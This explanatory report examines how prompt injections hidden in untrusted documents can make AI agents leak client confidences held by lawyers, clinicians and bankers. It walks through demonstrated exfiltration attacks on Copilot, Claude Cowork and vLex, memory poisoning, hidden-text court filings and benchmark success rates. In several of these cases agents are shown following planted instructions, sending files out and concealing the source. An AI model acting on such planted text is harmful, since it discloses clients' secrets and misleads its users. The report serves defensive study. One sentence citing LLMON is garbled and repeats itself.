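# Keeping client confidences when AI agents read untrusted documents

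## What are client confidences, and how can a document put them at risk?

A client confidence is information about a client or patient that a professional, such as a lawyer, clinician, accountant or banker, must keep secret, whatever its source. The duty of confidentiality is the professional's ongoing obligation not to reveal client confidences and to guard them against disclosure. Many professionals now use AI agents for some of their reading. These agents are language models that can answer questions and also take actions through tools, such as searching files or sending email. This creates a new way to break the duty, because a document can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model reading it follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's. If the agent can also open the client's file and send data outside, the writer may obtain a client confidence.

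Suppose a company is being sued, and its defence firm receives 10,000 documents from the other side in discovery, the stage of a case at which each party must hand over relevant papers. The firm uses an AI agent to read them. The agent can open the client's file to compare the documents with what the client has said, and it can send email to report to the lawyers. The file contains a memo from the firm to the client setting a settlement ceiling of $2.4 million, the most the company will pay to end the case. An opponent who learned that figure would have little reason to accept less.

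### The duty of confidentiality, legal privilege and data protection law

Lawyers often call such a memo "privileged", and it is, but the duty of confidentiality also protects it. Legal privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client withhold lawyer-client communications from a court or opponent. According to the official comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, legal privilege applies in proceedings that could force a lawyer to testify or produce evidence about a client, while the duty governs what the lawyer reveals the rest of the time.

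The duty also covers far more information than legal privilege does. Under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion *Confidentiality Obligations for Lawyer Blogging and Other Public Commentary* (2018), it extends to everything relating to the representation, including facts that anyone can look up. Suppose a judge's published order mentions that the company dismissed its safety manager. Privilege does not cover a public order, but the company's lawyer still may not repeat the fact without the client's consent or some other exception. The association's committee takes the same view of a client's identity, but acknowledges contrary authority: a California opinion that identity is usually not confidential, and a 2013 ruling in which Virginia's highest court protected a lawyer's blog posts about finished public trials. Even small details can breach the duty. Illinois suspended a public defender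 for 60 days over a blog that referred to clients by first name or jail number.

Data protection law protects identifiable people, whether or not they are clients. Under the UK definition, personal data must relate to an identified or identifiable natural person (*What is personal data*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national regulator). Information about companies is therefore not personal data, according to the ICO's *What is personal information*, and neither is information about the dead. But a dead client's right to confidentiality passes to the personal representatives, according to the Law Society's *Data processing*, guidance for solicitors in England and Wales.

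The settlement ceiling is a client confidence and falls under legal privilege, but it is probably not personal data because the client is a company. The firm could therefore meet every data protection requirement and still disclose the number its client most wants kept secret. The clinician's duty of confidentiality and data protection law both cover a patient's diagnosis in a clinic's records, but legal privilege ordinarily does not. The strictness of the duty also varies. A Minnesota lawyer must make reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, while English courts have called the duty unqualified, according to *Confidentiality of client information* by the SRA, which regulates solicitors.

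### What an agent reads, and who wrote it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent adds a program that gives the model a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), agents in commercial use can read a database, call a company's internal systems, send mail, and move money this way.

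The text a model reads as it works is called its context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single stream containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the conversation so far, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. When the defence firm's agent reaches document 4,117, its context might hold the software vendor's instructions, a lawyer's request to find everything about a certain inspection, notes on earlier documents and the full text of document 4,117. If the agent has also opened the settlement memo for comparison, the client's secret is in the same stream as the opponent's text, a few pages away.

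Narisetty and colleagues trust only the developer's instructions and the user's direct input. They treat everything else as untrusted, including web pages, email, the contents of files, the output of other agents and whatever the agent has saved to memory from earlier sessions. This strictness is reasonable even for a client's own file, because such a file usually contains letters from the opponent. In this report, a document is untrusted if someone outside the professional's control wrote its text or could have altered it.

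Professionals cannot avoid these documents, because their work requires reading them. Litigators read what opponents produce, lawyers on a deal read the counterparty's drafts, clinicians read forms and letters that patients bring in, and bankers read loan applicants' statements. Many more documents come from unknown third parties. Any large document production contains email from people who have nothing to do with the case, and anyone can write to an office inbox.

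Some of these writers have a motive to plant instructions for AI systems, and at least one litigant has already done so. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) describes a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group who put such instructions into a court filing in white 3-point type. He wanted a favourable ruling rather than a leak, and the judge revoked his electronic filing rights. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Biała czcionka na białym tle pułapką na prawnika* (2026), an interview with a cybersecurity specialist, warns lawyers about the same white-on-white trick in contracts. According to an article in LLRX, a web journal on law and technology, a planted instruction can also appear in visible prose, in quoted correspondence or in a file's metadata. In a production of 10,000 documents, the agent may be the only one that ever reads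 the page containing it.

### Why a model has no dependable boundary between instructions and material

Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers found a way to fix. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a formal language called SQL. Programmers used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a form directly into an SQL command. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a surname could change what the command did, and so read or alter the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after it because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

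Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database fixes what the query will do before the text is filled in. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as part of the command, so engineers did not have to get better at spotting malicious input.

This works because SQL has a grammar in which commands and values are different things. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty and colleagues observe, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Suppose one of the 10,000 documents is an old email asking a colleague to send Maria the draft by Friday. Nothing in the form of the sentence marks it as evidence of what a manager once wanted and not as an order to whoever is reading now. Ordinary business correspondence is full of such sentences.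 There is also a difference in the task. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an agent reviewing documents has to interpret them, or it is no use. It does so with the same machinery that it applies to its instructions: *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026)

A standard language model passes every token through one attention mechanism, the computation that determines how much each piece of text affects the output. This mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

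In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. He argues that a model only ever predicts the next token. He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to make attacks less likely and less harmful.

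Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as user request or tool result, and by training models to give tool results less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful practice, but not a hard security boundary. Ye and colleagues offer an explanation of why the tags fail. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag.

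Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as a user's message, so it depended almost entirely on the wording. This was one conversation in one model, but they found a similar pattern with user-style text in other models. If they are right, a model can give some of the supervising lawyer's authority to a passage in an opponent's document that sounds like a request from that lawyer, whatever tag surrounds it.

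Better training may narrow the gap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee perfect prevention in models that process both kinds of text together. Part of their argument concerns an ideal observer who sees one internal state of the model and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the two being equally common. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

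error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of states differ. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%, and the error disappears only when there is no overlap at all. Instructions and documents share a vocabulary, and the model turns the same word into the same initial vector (a list of numbers) in both, so at that stage some overlap is certain.

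Pant and colleagues assume rather than derive the overlap for later states, which already mix in the surrounding text. The probe results make this assumption plausible. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not give a failure rate, so planted instructions might still fool a model very rarely. The theorem does not apply where something outside the model decides which actions are allowed, or where the architecture itself keeps trusted and untrusted text separate.

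Some researchers are trying to build a separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors for data, so that the same word has a different representation in a document than in an instruction. Its models separate the two better, even without dedicated safety training. The LLMON method puts instructions and data into typed blocks with identifiers and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. Both methods improve how well a model separates the two, but neither guarantees separation the way a parameterised query does. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a leading authority on web application security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

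### The three conditions for a leak

When a model mistakes a document's text for an order, confidential data can leak only if the agent also has access to that data and a way to send it out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The last condition requires an outbound channel, meaning any route by which an agent's actions or output can carry data outside. Exfiltration is the transfer of confidential data to someone not entitled to it.

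The defence firm's agent meets all three conditions. It can open the client's file, it reads 10,000 documents from the opponent, and it can send email. A lawyer could give a good reason for each, but together they make the memo's safety depend on the model ignoring every planted instruction it meets. A leak is not certain, since models do not behave the same way every time and may ignore such an instruction.

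Removing any one condition blocks this kind of leak. Without access to the client's file, the agent has little to send the opponent except the opponent's own documents. Without the opponent's documents, the agent reads no text that the opponent planted, unless some is already in the client's file. Without an outbound channel, a planted instruction might still get the $2.4 million figure into a draft summary, but only the firm's lawyers, who are entitled to see the figure, would receive it.

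Some of the three are harder to remove than others. The firm has to review the documents, and its review would be worse without the client's file. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running record of leaks through real products, considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the three to remove. That seems right for the defence firm, whose agent could leave its reports in an internal folder instead of emailing them.

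Even without email, an agent can leak data through any tool that makes web requests, because the requested address can contain that data. The address of an image that a browser loads or a link that a lawyer clicks can carry data in the same way. The settlement ceiling would easily fit in any of these addresses. The three conditions can also be met at different times. If the agent saves notes from a hostile document to its memory on Monday, then opens the client's file on Thursday with email enabled, the opponent's text may be back in its context.

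## How does an instruction in a document get a client's information out?

The defence firm's settlement ceiling reaches the opponent only if a document arrives, the agent reads it, the agent fetches the memo, and the figure leaves by a route the firm has left open. Suppose document 4,117 is an old maintenance contract, and someone on the other side has added a paragraph of white text to its last page.

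The document containing the instruction reaches the agent in the ordinary way, because the firm asked for it and the firm's review software loads every file. The agent is almost as certain to read the instruction, since the firm has set it to read every page, whereas a planted email in a busy inbox is read only if an agent happens to retrieve it. Text-extraction software usually discards colour and font size, so a paragraph hidden in white text looks to the model like the rest of the contract.

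If the agent follows the paragraph, it searches for the memo that gives the client's position on settlement. The opponent does not need to know the memo's name or where the firm keeps it, because the agent has its own search tool. Once the agent has opened the memo, it puts the settlement figure into something that will be sent outside the firm.

The leak is hard to notice afterwards because nobody has broken into anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How we contain Claude across products* that when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

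Since 2025, researchers have carried out all four stages against several widely used products. The product cases below are all researchers' demonstrations, mostly from companies that sell security products, and none of the researchers reports a theft from an actual client. Such leaks leave little trace, so the lack of reported thefts is only modest reassurance. The first three stages are similar across the cases, but the way the information gets out differs.

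### An image that loads by itself

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built an attack that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. The attacker only had to send one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

Aim phrased the email as a routine request to its human recipient, which got it past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injection. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted text made Copilot write sensitive details from that material into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, and the details went out with the request. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user never has to click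 on anything.

Two other defences failed. Microsoft filtered external links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. Copilot's page also restricted the browser to loading images from a list of approved addresses. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was, and it would fetch any address passed to it, so Microsoft's own server sent the data to the attacker. The user saw an answer with what looked like a broken image. The answer didn't mention the email because the planted text included an instruction not to refer to it.

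Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit. That is fair in the sense that more than 10,000 businesses were using the product by mid-2024, but there is no evidence that anyone used the attack against a victim.

At the defence firm, a lawyer could trigger the leak by asking Copilot to summarise the client's settlement position. That request brings the memo into the same context as the opponent's email. The opponent would then get the figure, even though the summary the lawyer received was correct.

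SearchLeak, published in June 2026, got data out in a similar way but began with a link instead of a document. Varonis, which discovered the attack, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address with the attacker's text in the part meant for a search query. When the user clicked, Copilot treated the query as an instruction and searched the user's mail. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after Copilot had finished writing them, but the browser displayed the answer as it came in and had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list and whose image search fetched the attacker's address.

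Varonis, which also sells security products, warns that the attack could reach calendars and stored files as well as mail. The example on its page extracts only the title of one email, though a title can contain a login code or the name of a takeover target. Microsoft patched the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* records no reports of exploitation.

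In December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each started from an unread email that Copilot retrieved while handling a legitimate request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). In the code attack, the block on outbound traffic described in Microsoft's documentation did not work. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route went through Bing. Microsoft patched the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no customer affected. The "hackers" in the title of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) were Cato's researchers, not criminals.

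Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Cato's team, which found EchoLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made". The record supports that judgement. In eighteen months, researchers published at least five ways of getting data out of Copilot, and in at least three of them one of Microsoft's own services sent the data out. Microsoft closed each route before the public heard of it. But Copilot still read outsiders' text alongside the organisation's secrets after the fixes, so the next open route was just as useful to an attacker.

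### An answer that runs as a web page

Browsers act on other kinds of web code besides images. The page that displayed answers from Vincent AI, a legal research assistant made by vLex, would run almost any code that appeared in them. vLex counts eight of the ten largest global law firms among its customers. PromptArmor, which found the flaw, sells monitoring of the AI products its customers buy, so it has a commercial interest in flaws like this one.

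PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes the demonstration, from December 2025. The attacker controlled one document, the kind a lawyer might find online while looking for case law. The document ended with a false witness quotation, in white text, that contained web code. The user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list its direct quotations. Vincent included the false one, and the browser treated the code as part of vLex's own page. A copy of the vLex login screen then covered the conversation, and anything the user typed into it went to the attacker's server.

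The demonstration extracted a password, but no client files. PromptArmor also got code to run in the user's browser and display the session cookies, which keep a user logged in. An attacker who stole those cookies could act as the lawyer inside vLex and read the client material stored there. PromptArmor describes this as a risk and did not carry it out. It says it found no way to move data between vLex customers. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them.

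The case is unusual because Vincent obeyed its user. The user asked for quotations and Vincent supplied them, so a model trained to ignore instructions in documents might have done the same. The fault was in the page that displayed the answer. A firm that asks its vendor only how well the model resists prompt injection would miss this fault.

### A destination on the approved list

Many agents can reach only a short list of internet addresses, but this restriction does not always prevent exfiltration. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had such a list. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor published a way to get data out despite the list.

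In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a "skill", a file of reusable instructions that an agent follows to do a task. People share skills online, and an attacker has written this one, with hidden instructions in white 1-point type with almost no line spacing. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the property files with the skill, the agent uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account. That file is a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asks for approval.

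The upload succeeded because the attacker's account was with Anthropic. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list of permitted addresses. The hidden passage supplied the attacker's own access key, so the file went to that address and into the attacker's storage.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, and hid the instruction in a skill. A user loads a skill for the agent to follow, so an instruction is easier to hide there than in a contract the agent is only supposed to read. PromptArmor maintains that an ordinary document would have worked too, but the main demonstration did not test one. In a separate test, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route after reading a malicious technical guide, which is a closer parallel to an opponent's document than a skill is.

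In 2025, before the Cowork leak, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found the same upload route in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the flaw. Anthropic has since described the Cowork leak in its own engineering account, which matches PromptArmor's on the main points. Its software now rejects any upload that does not carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic also now treats adding an address to an approved list as giving the agent every function that anyone can use at that address, including ones that store a stranger's files.

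Willison records two cases in which other vendors made the same mistake and data left through an address on the vendor's approved list. In one, PromptArmor planted text in an email to a user of the mail program Superhuman. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant sent the contents of dozens of other messages, including legal, medical and financial information, to a form on Google's servers. Superhuman had approved that Google address for loading images, and a Google form saves whatever data arrives in the request. In the other, researchers at Noma Security put text into a public enquiry form that fed Salesforce's sales agent. One of Salesforce's approved web addresses had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the email addresses of sales leads. Both companies issued fixes. A bank that lets an agent read loan enquiries from its website takes in strangers'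 text in much the same way.

Stricter rules can also leave a gap. Claude's chat product has a tool for opening web pages, which Anthropic designed so that the model could not make up an address with data in it. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Willison (2026) explains that it also followed links on pages it had already opened, which Ayush Paul exploited. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of links, and a false explanation of why an AI system had to spell out its user's name to get in. Claude spelled out the name by opening one link at a time, and Paul's server recorded the sequence.

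Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had stored from earlier conversations. He did not take a document, but with ten links, one for each digit, an agent could spell out a seven-figure settlement ceiling in seven steps, and each step would look like reading a page. Anthropic declined to pay Paul a reward because it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, also reports this fix.

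### A message that nobody has to approve

The obvious remedy is to ask a person before any information leaves. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, does this before sending an email or a Teams message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that the agent sent messages addressed to the user without asking, and that the user had no setting to change this.

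An agent can leak a user's files by sending that user a message. Teams and Outlook load external images when someone opens a message, and Copilot Cowork can create download links that work for anyone who has them. In the demonstration, the attacker controlled a skill file of 81 lines, five of which were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's files, put them into image addresses, and posted the result to the user in Teams. Opening the message sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files, which held financial records and personal data. Copilot Cowork's activity display never showed the content of the message.

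The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. PromptArmor first let the product choose between two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. When it then selected Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two, the attack succeeded again with the same text and took more files. PromptArmor attributes the problem to the product's design rather than a bug, and reports no fix from Microsoft.

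An agent that can write only to the defence firm's own lawyers can still leak information if their mail program loads images from outside. A report saved in an internal folder is safer, provided that the program that opens it doesn't load anything from outside. An approval prompt might not have stopped the leak either. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests.

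PromptArmor describes a second flaw in the same product in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. In the demonstration, the user had the agent use a skill from the internet to check a contract against a proposal for inconsistencies, a task that could easily come from a law firm. The skill produced a proper report, but it also contained a script, so the attacker relied more on ordinary malicious code than on fooling the model. The script ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access, but a service outside the sandbox would fetch files from any address the script gave it.

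The attacker could send commands and receive the results through that service, and used it to read an email thread about a deal. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

### From one client's matter into another's

A client confidence can also reach the wrong person inside the law firm. Each matter (one client's case or transaction) has its own file and list of people allowed to see it. One team may be defending the company in its lawsuit while another advises a bidder for the company's main competitor. If the bidder's price turns up in a summary for the litigation team, the firm has disclosed a client confidence to people who had no right to it.

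Agents make this easier because they usually take on the access rights of the person using them. Copilot Cowork can read nearly everything that its user can, according to PromptArmor. If a partner can open the files for 30 active matters, so can the partner's agent. The access lists that keep other lawyers out don't separate those files from one another, so a paragraph planted in one matter could send the agent into any of the others. When PromptArmor ran its attack on Opus 4.7, the agent took every document from the user's earlier sessions that week, which for most lawyers would cover several clients.

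An instruction in a document can also expose stored conversations. Rehberger's original upload attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, used Claude's ability to search past conversations, saved the most recent one, and aimed to upload that rather than a file from the current task. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* notes that even a Claude session with no tools connected has access to a good deal of sensitive material through its history and memory. If a lawyer has discussed one client's divorce with an assistant, an instruction hidden in another client's documents may later be able to reach that conversation.

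Shared libraries can carry planted text between teams. In Vincent AI, users can share a collection of documents with named people or with the whole organisation. PromptArmor advises sharing only with named people if the collection might contain untrusted documents. If the whole organisation has access, text that an opponent planted in one case could be read by a colleague's assistant working on another.

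None of these demonstrations moved information between two clients of the same firm. They show agents accessing other sessions and folders on an attacker's behalf, and in a firm those would ordinarily hold different matters. An attacker may not be necessary. An agent looking for a useful precedent could copy a clause, including its price, from another client's contract, and a clinician's agent could put one patient's test result into another patient's letter.

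An attacker can also use a leak between matters to get information out of the firm. Suppose the attacker writes the white paragraph in document 4,117 to request examples of comparable settlements. The agent finds a confidential one in another client's file and adds it to its draft. The lawyer assumes the example is public and quotes it in a letter to the opponent. In this version the agent has no email tool, but the information still gets out because the lawyer sends it.

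### Instructions that outlast the document

A planted instruction can also take effect after the session in which the agent first read it, because the agent's memory can bring the text back later. Anthropic lists other places where an injection can persist: files of standing instructions, working folders, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. An injection in any of these loads again whenever the agent starts.

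Copilot Cowork automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. PromptArmor warns in its guide to the product that a malicious skill in that folder can therefore influence one conversation after another. In Vincent AI, malicious code in a saved conversation could run again each time the user opened that conversation.

Researchers have also planted text in assistants' memory, which takes a little more work to reach. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* used an image with dark text on a black background to plant false facts about the user in Claude's memory. The planted text did not tell Claude to send data anywhere, but exhibits and scanned patient forms are images too and could carry hidden text the same way. In August 2026 Varonis went further with CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws that combined malicious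 links with poisoned memory to leak data. Microsoft patched the flaws, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

An agent can recognize an attack and still save parts of it to memory. IronCore Labs, which sells data security software, sent malicious emails to OpenClaw, an agent that writes daily notes for later reference. Running on ChatGPT 5.4, the agent recognized many of the emails as attacks and referred the doubtful ones to its user. But parts of the attacks ended up in its notes, sometimes word for word. A later session would then find the attacker's wording in the agent's own notes, with nothing to show that it came from an outsider. Anthropic describes a similar danger in groups of agents, where one agent may trust another's report more than the raw document behind it.

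Scheduled tasks run with nobody watching who might notice a leak. A weekly review like the one PromptArmor exploited is an obvious task to schedule. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that an injection in Claude Cowork could schedule itself to repeat.

The settlement example would be much worse if the leak were repeated. Suppose the defence firm has its agent prepare a status report every Friday, and the white paragraph is now in the agent's notes. In March the opponent learns that the ceiling is $2.4 million. After a bad deposition in May the client raises it to $3 million, and that Friday the opponent learns the new figure. Deleting document 4,117 would not stop this, because the paragraph would still be in the agent's notes.

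## Do adversaries plant instructions, and do current agents obey them?

People involved in lawsuits have hidden instructions to AI systems in court papers, and courts in Connecticut and Brazil have punished them for it. In the known cases, they were trying to influence how an AI system read a document. No theft of client confidences by this method has been publicly confirmed. If someone does try it, the result will depend heavily on the model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in simulated legal work, and the attacks succeeded between 9.5% and 76.6% of the time across the agents they tested.

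### Hidden text in court filings

Matthew Elliott, the Connecticut plaintiff who hid text in white type, was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. He filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that he hid instructions at the top and bottom of the motion for any AI system reading it to agree with the motion. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's finding that the hidden text also instructed such systems to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as an error and correct it in Elliott's favour.

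*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader found the text because he was reading on paper and noticed unusual white space. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and specifically warned him about concealing text. Elliott hid text in a later filing anyway, and again on the morning of the hearing, when he included a greeting to whoever might find it. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. On 6 August he ordered Elliott to file only on paper from then on, but let the lawsuit continue. Bush and Gray think this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

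*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an email in which Elliott again defended the audit. He argued that if no AI system was reading the filings, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if one was, the audit had worked. The first claim was wrong, since a person with a printout discovered the instruction. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect. The case is therefore good evidence that a litigant will try this, but no evidence about whether it works.

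A case closer to the defence firm's worry had already occurred in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, where two lawyers filed an employment claim for R$842,500 with a line of white text in the petition. According to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for a Brazilian state bar, the line was an instruction for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions it had.

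The judge concluded that the lawyers meant to mislead any AI system that the opposing party or the court might use, according to the translation in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. Lee and Wood, like Bush and Gray, describe the incident as an attack on the court's AI. But contesting a petition and challenging its documents is the defendant's job, so the instruction best suited an agent working for the defendant's lawyer. It would have reached such an agent if the lawyer had asked one to draft the defence.

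The defendant never answered the claim, so no such lawyer existed, but the court's own AI tool, Galileu, read the petition. AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces a translated notice from the regional court that developed the tool. According to the notice, Galileu flagged the hidden text and kept it out of the material it processed, and the judge then examined the passage himself. On 12 May 2026 he fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about $16,000, and reported them to the bar. He held that the offence was complete once they had filed the document, whether or not it misled any AI system.

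The fine may not have deterred everyone. A labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer for a hidden instruction aimed at Galileu, according to an AI-generated OECD summary, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (July 2026).

### From skewing a summary to stealing a secret

No court, regulator or established news outlet has confirmed a case in which a planted instruction made a professional's AI agent leak client confidences. EchoLeak, which Bush and Gray cite as an incident in which a malicious email reportedly caused a silent leak, was a demonstration by Aim Labs with no known victim. Outside the professions, Chen and colleagues refer to a growing number of real incidents in which attackers manipulated agents. Their examples are leaked access keys, deleted data and unauthorised transactions.

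Every confirmed case from a lawsuit involves a court filing, but that is weak evidence that opponents plant instructions only in filings. A filing goes to a judge, and often onto a public website. Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, downloaded Elliott's filings and found the hidden text itself. A discovery production goes only to the other side, so far fewer people could notice instructions planted there.

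There is also reason to think that theft really is rarer. Someone who plants an instruction to steal data has to say where to send it, and that destination is evidence. If the instruction is in document 4,117, the defence firm also has a record of who produced it. Opponents may have the strongest motive for theft, but an opposing lawyer would risk a career, and perhaps prosecution, to learn a settlement figure. A stranger who emails the firm from a throwaway address risks much less and has a better chance of getting away with it.

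Some outsiders have both a motive and a way to plant instructions. Bush and Gray point out that third parties can submit earlier publications to the US patent office for the file on a competitor's application. A company that wants a competitor's patent narrowed can therefore put a document in front of the competitor's lawyers, who may well give it to an AI tool to analyse. If that tool can also open the client's unpublished plans, the company could use instructions in the document to try to obtain them.

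Lee and Wood argue that the courtroom cases are the least dangerous kind of prompt injection, because the harm depends on whether anything screens the document and on what the tool can do with its output. They contrast these cases with Vincent AI, where hidden text could show a lawyer a false login screen. Their argument seems right, since the Brazilian lawyers' method would have become an attempt at theft with only a different instruction and an AI reader that had email and access to the client's file.

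### How often agents obeyed in simulated workplaces

DTap is a collection of more than 50 simulated programs, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, in which researchers can attack agents without harming anyone. It has 3,876 attack tasks across 14 domains of work. In 1,998 of these, the attack is indirect, meaning that a harmless user asks for ordinary work and a third party has planted an instruction where the agent will encounter it. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker.

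Chen and colleagues had an AI agent write the attacks. It planted an instruction, watched how a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1 responded, and revised the instruction if it failed, for up to ten rounds. They then replayed the resulting attack unchanged against other agents. A program decided whether each attack had succeeded by checking the outcome, for example whether the data had arrived in the attacker's account. This is stricter than asking another model to judge, and an attack still counted as successful if the agent apologised afterwards.

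The same model can behave differently in different agent frameworks (the programs that run a model as an agent), so Chen and colleagues report results for each combination. These are the attack success rates for indirect attacks:

| Framework and model | All 14 domains | Legal | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 56.3% | 49.1% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 66.2% | 47.2% | 40.4% |
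| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 76.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 58.1% | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 65.0% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.6% | 51.7% | 7.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 40.7% | 19.1% | 15.5% |

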